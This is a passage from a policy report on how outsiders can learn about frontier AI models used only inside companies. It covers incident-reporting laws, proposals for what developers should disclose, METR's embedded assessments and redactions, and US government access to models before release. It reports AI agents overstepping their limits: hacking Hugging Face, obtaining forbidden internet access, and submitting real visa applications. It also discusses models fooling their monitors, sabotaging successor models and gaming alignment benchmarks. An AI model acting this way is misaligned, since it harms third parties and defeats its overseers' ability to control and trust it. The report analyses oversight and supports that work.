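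*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, is more hopeful. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims, whereas Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in the statute. The disagreement is partly about timing, since the Carnegie report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Much depends on choices the state is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort the reports they receive.

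### The federal position

No general federal law in the United States requires developers to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) sets out the older rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its products' safety. But if a company discovers alarming behaviour in testing that has not compromised data or harmed investors or customers, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

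The White House began to address incident disclosure in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model told to complete a practice copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the administration's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

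The guidance defines an incident in a way that is better for horizon scanning than either state law's definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. It excludes cases where an attacker mainly caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The visa applications and the Medicare breach would probably both count. However, the guidance is not binding, so American developers' legal duties still depend on the narrower definitions in state law.

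Congress could change what companies must disclose. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a bill introduced on 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Ted Lieu's office, describes what seems to be the same bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would send reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Because the bill covers capabilities as well as incidents, it could give officials a warning before anything went wrong. The proposed FRONTIER Act, discussed in *Congress moves at tech pace*, combines incident reporting with transparency rules and independent audits. It would also override state law in three areas, so it could replace some existing duties as well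 as add new ones.

On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate homeland security subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face attack, patterns in agent risks across the industry and ways to better anticipate future incidents. That range is important because a duty to report only completed attacks would supply very little of the information needed to anticipate future ones.

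The senators also considered liability as a remedy. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wants developers to face product-liability standards. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent incidents, but it could also make them more reluctant to describe those that occur.

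### What a useful disclosure would contain

Existing laws specify little about what a report on internal models should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with a list of questions for developers about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The answers would help an outside scanner even without access to the model, as one question on each topic shows.

Under the proposal's capabilities category, companies would disclose how an internal model is related to their public ones. If a company discloses that it distilled its public model from the internal one, an outsider who finds that the public model can break into hospital software has good reason to suspect that the internal model can too, and probably better. If the internal model comes from an entirely new training run, tests on the public model are much weaker evidence of what the internal one can do. Disclosing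 the relationship also helps people trace flaws, because a fault in one model may appear in others trained on its output.

The questions on usage include what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Suppose that share falls from 95% to 70% over six months. At 1,000 changes a month, the number of unreviewed changes rises from 50 to 300, which gives a misaligned model six times as many opportunities to sabotage its successor unnoticed. If AI has also tripled the number of changes, 900 go unreviewed. Under the proposal, companies would report only the percentage, but a scanner would also need the total number of changes.

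Developers would describe how they have stress-tested their safety mitigations, including whether they have tried to get a model to fool its monitors. A full answer would help estimate how many incidents go undetected. If a company's monitors catch 80% of the bad behaviour that testers stage, and they have caught 40 real cases, the true number is probably around 50. If they catch only 20%, it is probably closer to 200. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than staged attempts, so these estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

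Governance covers rules for staff, reviews of company practice and who has access to the models. It also includes a list of prohibited uses, such as letting a model alter its own weights or put code into live systems without human approval. If a company published this list and later removed the ban on models altering their own weights, outsiders could infer that it had started to allow this or was about to. The list would not show whether anyone obeyed it. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents obtained internet access that the company had forbidden.

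Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. This would address much of the problem of models changing after they are tested, provided that companies don't label major updates as minor.

Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. It would cover means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaving models and malicious insiders. The developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, rather than on a fixed schedule. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due around 24 February.

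Charnock and colleagues propose that companies answer particular questions, so that outsiders can compare the answers between companies and over time. Delaney and colleagues want the developer to argue that the model is safe to use. This makes the company connect its facts to a conclusion, but also gives it more room to choose which facts to present. Outsiders would learn most from having both the answers and the argument, with the argument citing figures that the company must report anyway. Delaney and colleagues would give most information about insider threats only to regulators, because a public account of how staff could abuse a system would help a disloyal employee.

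### Secrets and delay

Companies have some good reasons to resist disclosure. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of model families and computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. A rival that learns a company has shifted a lot of computing power to internal research may feel it has to do the same, which would speed up the race. A description of safeguards could help a thief, or a misaligned model that got hold of it.

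Their main remedy is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get short summaries, while regulators and trusted outside reviewers would receive sensitive material in confidence. Companies could also publish some facts after a delay. For computing power, Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures, which hide the absolute amounts. A developer could set its internal computing use in January at 100 and report 220 in June. Rivals wouldn't learn how many chips it had, but a scanner would see that internal use had more than doubled.

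The timing model shows that delayed publication can come too late to warn anyone. In the hospital example, the internal agent's break-in came 40 days after staff began using the model. If the company had published the model's hacking ability 30 days after internal use began, hospitals would have had ten days' warning. With a 60-day delay, they would have learned of it 20 days after the break-in, and with a 90-day delay, only two days before the model went on sale. Delayed publication therefore suits facts that change slowly, such as how models are related, much better than a new and dangerous ability.

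Confidential reporting can solve this only if the official who gets the early report acts on it. For example, a regulator could tell hospitals to patch a type of software without naming the company or the model. The state laws allow officials to share incident reports within government, but they don't create a service for issuing such warnings. An official who worries about exposing trade secrets may also keep quiet, and California tells its officials to strongly consider those risks before passing a report on.

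Some of the industry's fears look exaggerated. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview and disclosed its large gain in hacking ability before any general release, and was preparing to sell shares to the public within months. This suggests that test scores are among the safer things to publish. But Anthropic chose what to reveal, so its example doesn't show that disclosing every item on the list would be harmless.

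### Reasons not to look

A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. In California, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident, and the summary due every three months covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less and reviews fewer logs has less to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing billions of agent runs. That search cost money and led to a rebuke from a prime minister.

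Lawsuits give companies another reason not to report incidents candidly. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company knew and what its engineers understood, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Liu reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI in a California court ten weeks after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The group wants an injunction over the attack, not money, and OpenAI says the case has no merit, but the suit could still make other companies more reluctant to disclose incidents.

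Two rules in these laws give some protection against deliberate ignorance, though both still depend on someone inside the company looking for problems. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must cover the risks of internal use, so a company that promised regular assessments and then stopped doing them would be breaking the law. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can start running when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to postpone a report by never reaching a conclusion.

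GovAI, a think tank, recommends extending incident reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. One way would be to limit the use of a report filed promptly as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving the company liable for the harm. Victims would object if this made their cases harder to prove. Protecting only near-miss reports would be easier to defend, since near misses have no victims, and would still produce most of the early warnings.

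Regulators could also require every developer to report how many agent runs it had and what share of them it reviewed. Without these figures, a company that found no incidents after reviewing 1% of its runs can look better than one that found ten after reviewing all of them. The figures reveal little about a model's design, so companies could publish them without much risk.

### Reports that say very little

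A company can also comply with a disclosure law while telling readers almost nothing. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redactions at least show readers where something is missing, whereas a developer writing a summary can leave out an awkward test result without marking the omission.

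The ban on materially false or misleading statements gives lawyers a reason to replace exact claims, which could turn out to be wrong, with vague ones that nobody could disprove. "We have monitoring in place for internal agents" is much safer to write than "our monitors review 94% of agent actions within an hour", but much less useful to someone trying to detect hazards from outside. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt, which should make lawyers less wary of exact claims, but a cautious company may not want to rely on that exemption.

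Charnock and colleagues propose a high-level summary to avoid leaking secrets, but this makes the problem worse for the public, because such a summary can be accurate and still contain almost no information. CalMatters (2025) had already listed the lack of full public visibility among SB 53's limitations. The best fix is probably to require a few standard figures instead of a longer summary. The percentage of changes that were reviewed, for example, is short enough to publish and hard to make vague, and if a company reports it for three quarters and then stops, everyone can see the omission.

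Someone still needs to check standard figures. A company could raise its review rate by counting a two-second glance as expert review, or by splitting simple changes into many small ones. Readers couldn't detect either trick from the published number, so they would have to trust the company or rely on an assessor who had seen the records.

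## What do independent assessors with inside access learn, and what may they publish?

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator with access to a developer's internal models, staff or records. Embedded assessors can learn things that readers can't learn from a published percentage, such as whether "expert review" means a careful reading or a two-second glance. METR did much of this work in 2026. It examined the agents inside four companies, spent eleven weeks studying the pace of Anthropic's research, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR could generally publish its conclusions, but the companies decided how much of the supporting evidence readers could see.

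Donors fund METR. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can therefore afford to turn down an assignment, but it still needs companies to give it access.

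### What an assessor can see

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering), and the companies told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in the second week of that period, but the public didn't hear of the model until April. An assessment with this timing can therefore cover a model before outsiders know it exists.

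METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models, and it designed the exercise so that assessors could repeat it at intervals, whether or not a product release was near. This approach suits models that a company never plans to release.

Like Delaney and colleagues, METR asked about means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. An outsider could have made a fair guess about means from the public models. Inside access helped most with assessing opportunity, because that depends on each company's permissions and monitoring, which outsiders can't observe. METR staff also spent three weeks testing monitoring systems at Anthropic and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found previously unknown weaknesses in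 both companies' systems.

METR later assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and why. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, which adds up to a little over half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

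Outsiders knew much less about the causes of the speed-up than about its size. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old rate, assuming the causes add up. METR calls its 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews help to explain the uncertainty, because Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls in October, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

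METR also learned that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but that researchers saw "signs of life". That remark may be more useful for horizon scanning than the 80% figure, because it describes an early sign of a hazard that no benchmark yet measures. METR got it by talking to the people doing the work.

### What companies can remove

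The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the published text, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. They could still influence it in other ways, for instance by leaving the exercise before approving the use of their non-public information. A company could make this "silent exit", as METR calls it, for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had left.

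Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that companies removed a number of interesting details without any note in the text. It also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

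METR says that the need to stay on good terms with the companies affected the design of the exercise and its decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but the relationship gave METR an extra reason to judge a claim weak. A regulator who wanted to know which of the four companies to worry about would get little help from the report. A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

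Redactions went much further in the Anthropic assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of what it had seen but could not describe, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds.

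Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help another do the same. Attackers could also steal secrets from assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But these reasons don't show that each redaction was necessary, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check.

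Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic publishes its own measure of how it divides its computing power, but readers have no outside confirmation of it. METR could report that the check had been planned and dropped, though it could not have mentioned a company that silently withdrew from the assessment.

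METR disclosed a conflict of interest too. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Companies and assessors recruit from the same small group of specialists, so conflicts like this will probably be common.

### Checking Anthropic's own case

In May 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

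Much of the disagreement concerned a survey of Anthropic staff. METR criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key research domain.

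The February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

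The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Assessors can help outsiders by reporting a conclusion like this without revealing the examples behind it.

On 5 November, METR published its review of another part of the same August report, using the private version and the data from its eleven weeks of work. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold for AI research automation. The public report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but Brinsa explains that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true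 figure above 2 plausible. Anthropic may have been honest in both versions, but only readers of the private one could see how close its estimate was to 2.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk every time, so its verdicts changed little between May and November, but the reviews themselves are less comforting. By October, METR's reassurance depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and its own staff were finding that those capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that limited capability would be the first safety argument companies could no longer make.

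The reviews also come late. METR published the November review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic's best model would have gained about nine points on the capabilities index in that time, at the pace shown in the company's April figures.

### Why silence means less for an internal-only model

METR's May review relied partly on the absence of public reports. This was reasonable for Opus 4.6 because anyone could buy access to it. If the model could have automated most of the work in drug discovery, for example, some customer would probably have noticed and said so publicly.

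Suppose that *n* outside groups try a model on this sort of research. If the model really can automate the work, each group has a chance *r* of noticing and publishing the fact. Treating the groups as independent, the chance that nobody reports anything is

chance of silence = (1 − *r*)^*n*

With 500 groups and a 1% chance for each, the chance of silence is about 0.7%. A capable model would almost certainly have been noticed, so silence is strong evidence that the model can't do it. If a developer gives the model only to 20 partners, the chance rises to 82%. For an internal-only model, *n* is zero and silence is certain, whatever the model can do. (Real groups talk to each other and try similar things, so even the first figure is too optimistic.)

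The company's own researchers use the model and might well notice such an ability, but they usually can't publish what they see, and the company decides how to summarise it. An assessor therefore has to use tests, interviews and staff surveys to replace the evidence that customers would have provided. Tests need access to the model, which METR did not have in its eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's criticism in May shows how weak a survey can be. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 internal and METR had been unable to test it, METR might have refused to endorse the company's conclusion, even though the model would have been just as safe.

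### Six days at OpenAI

After an incident, a company can also decide which part of it an assessor may investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Wijk and colleagues describe their scope as a longer period starting on 26 June, but they concentrated on the week OpenAI had defined.

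noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the investigators produced a 91-page report and took no payment from OpenAI. The investigators stated that, except where indicated in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The choice of dates probably hid more than the redactions did. The chosen week began on the day OpenAI resumed testing after finding the hijacked server, and it ended six days before the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did and how they cooperated, but they were much less able to explain why people at OpenAI let the test continue or why the company took so long to notice an attack by its own models.

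METR had published its own ideas about such investigations in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes some of the access METR wanted, including searching training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, which nobody could do with a frontier model in six days.

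A commenter on the LessWrong version of Wijk and colleagues' report blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies wouldn't offer this voluntarily, the commenter said, legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents.

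The criticism of the terms seems fair, but it doesn't show that the investigators should have refused them. METR's account of its work with the four companies suggests that it would accept an offer like this because it depends on companies continuing to invite it. If it had declined, readers would have had only OpenAI's 37-page technical report, Hugging Face's account of the intrusion and whatever outside researchers could piece together from public traces, none of which gave an independent view of the agents' reasoning. The stronger objection is that readers may see the word "independent" and miss the dates.

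### Publishing evidence or verdicts

Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, later wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. It argues that most proposals for outside assessors would have them verify companies' safety claims, but that these claims are too vague for anyone to verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark.

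Cotra therefore wants assessors to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Readers would still have to trust that an assessor was not lying, but they could examine the evidence themselves and disagree with its judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects publishing evidence to help in three ways. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to do privately because sharing detailed information with competitors is socially and legally awkward. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but stand to gain much less than company staff from faster AI development, could contribute to safety standards. Publishing evidence would also expose poor assessors. If an assessor publishes only a general judgement, readers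 can't easily tell whether it investigated properly, which makes it easier for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra wants companies to learn from what assessors publish, but Anthropic redacts information because its competitors could learn from it. The seriousness of this conflict depends on the subject. Learning how to monitor agents makes a rival safer, but learning how to automate research speeds it up. This may partly explain why the investigators at OpenAI could publish so much and METR's team at Anthropic so little. If so, evidence transparency will be hardest to achieve for AI research automation, where public signals are also weakest.

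Even in the OpenAI case, the investigators described their methods in an appendix but did not share their prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of their report can interpret the incident about as well as they can.

METR has tightened its rules since the exercise with the four companies. Under the transparency approach it published on 14 October 2026, METR had the right in the Anthropic assessment to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This prevents a heavily redacted report from looking complete, though it gives readers no additional evidence.

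A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", with the aim of evaluators understanding the company's systems as well as the company does. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The terms give Anthropic no veto over METR's risk analyses, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

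The table compares the terms of four pieces of work from 2026.

| Work | What the assessors could see | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the final text | Some details, not always marked |
| Hugging Face investigation | Material at OpenAI over six days, mostly about one week | Redaction | Nothing else important, beyond what the text marks |
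| October review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Anthropic acceleration assessment | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's formal powers over a review don't reliably predict how it will use them. Anthropic could have stopped the October review but removed nothing from it, even though the reviewers were sharply critical. In November, the right to redact was enough for it to remove most of the key evidence. Redactions seem to have depended more on whether the material could help a competitor than on whether it embarrassed the company, which is mildly reassuring.

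Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Several assessors could help readers even if redactions stay this heavy, because a conclusion that two teams reach separately is harder to dismiss than one team's finding. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A repeatable test would let a second team check the first team's work without either team publishing anything secret.

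### How to read a redacted report

A reader can sometimes judge how much the redacted evidence mattered by comparing the visible part of a report with its conclusion. METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace, which drew on redacted evidence, was close to the 1.9 it got from the published benchmark scores, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed the estimate much. METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up is harder to assess. The public can see little more than some remarks from interviews and a few Slack polls, so readers have to take most of the figure on trust.

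Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a hint that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. The missing passages could be alarming, reassuring or inconclusive. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is a serious loss for forecasters. METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check how hard it looked or what it ruled out.

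How much a bare verdict should change a reader's mind depends on the assessor. Suppose someone thinks that there is a 20% chance that a company's internal agents are dangerous. A rigorous assessor correctly gives safe agents a verdict of "low risk" 90% of the time, but also gives that verdict to dangerous agents 30% of the time. (All of these numbers are invented.) After a verdict of "low risk", the chance that the agents are dangerous is

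(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 8%

An assessor who is too friendly to the company might miss dangerous agents 70% of the time. The chance of danger would then be 16%, hardly better than the reader's starting estimate. Both assessors would have published the same two-word verdict, so a reader who sees nothing else can't tell which kind of assessor wrote it. This is why Cotra's point about exposing poor assessors matters so much for heavily redacted reports.

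METR's record is a reason to give its verdicts a fair amount of weight even when readers cannot see the evidence. It told the public that Anthropic's survey was weak, that the company's monitoring looked worse from inside and that its models might already have crossed a threshold. An assessor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published all this. METR also criticised redactions, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", even though it acknowledges that it could lose access in future for such criticism. Verdicts from an assessor without such a record would deserve less weight, however good its access was.

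### Companies that decline

METR has so far worked inside companies only with their consent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, also had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

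Companies with something to hide have the most reason to decline an assessment, so the companies that outsiders read about may be safer than the rest. Letting participants withdraw without disclosure makes this worse. Suppose six companies join an assessment and two of them (33%) monitor their agents badly. If one of those two withdraws, the published report covers five companies, of which one (20%) has poor monitoring. If both withdraw, the report covers only the four companies with better monitoring, and readers can't tell that any others took part.

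There is no evidence that a company left METR's exercise in this way, but the exercise's terms mean that readers can't rule it out. METR's general secrecy makes outside checks even harder. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) explains that for work on non-public models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by codename. This protects companies' secrets well, but outsiders may never learn about an assessment that a company abandoned.

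Still, METR had sensible reasons to let companies withdraw without publicity. The exercise had no established template, and some companies might not have joined if leaving meant bad press. An assessment of four willing companies is much better than none. Some of the assessments that companies have invited have also been unflattering. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace appeared less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down.

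The argument for silence gets weaker as assessments become routine. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have already promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so they would find a refusal harder to explain. Before work began, an assessor could announce which companies it had invited, and it could later publish which had finished. It would not need to reveal why a company had left or what it had learned there. In the example with six companies, readers would then know that two were missing, and a regulator would know which companies to question first.

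## What can governments see that the public cannot?

The regulator in that example knows which companies to question first, but may not know which models to ask about. Unlike other outsiders, governments can force a company to answer, use classified information to judge what a model can do, and stop a company from sharing a model. In 2026, though, most government access to frontier models began when a company was planning a release, so officials were not guaranteed to see models kept for internal use.

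### Thirty days before release

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

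The 30-day period ends when limited access begins, so officials can be the first outsiders to use a model. If the framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had taken part, the government could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 12 days after staff got it and 30 days before the announcement. But if a company uses a model for six months before sharing it with partners, officials get access for only the last month.

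The White House showed companies the finished framework in early August. Mills reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense if the aim is to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to buy, but it is a poor way to look for hazards inside a lab, because staff may be using a quite different version of the model. Joseph Hoefer, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), called the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", which seems accurate.

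The classified tests also cover only hacking, so a model that is average at hacking but very good at biology, or at deceiving its overseers, could fall below the threshold.

PPC Land compares the order to a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Unlike the order, the older rule required reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to, so the duty began with training and a company could not avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

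The government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before deployment since 2024. This testing, too, is voluntary and depends on a lab planning to release the model.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Spencer Fane, another law firm, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

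The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which makes it the clearest American case of a government restricting internal use. But officials acted because of a problem with released models. They had reportedly learned that users could get around the safeguards on hacking, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. A leaked version of the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and did not mention successors. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training one in late June, and the order would not have stopped foreign staff from using it. Officials can apply export controls to an internal-only model only after they learn that it exists.

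Commerce restored access for specific trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, quotes OpenAI's objection to making this kind of process "the long-term default". The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July.

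In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. His argument is persuasive for released models, but no licence, formal or de facto, covers models used only inside the labs.

Releasing a powerful model now carries a risk of delay or sudden withdrawal, while using it internally carries almost none. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that is undecided about a release has a new reason to keep the model inside. The delays also affect outside scanners, who waited 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended before they could test GPT-5.6.

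### Dates for auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists each company's promises.

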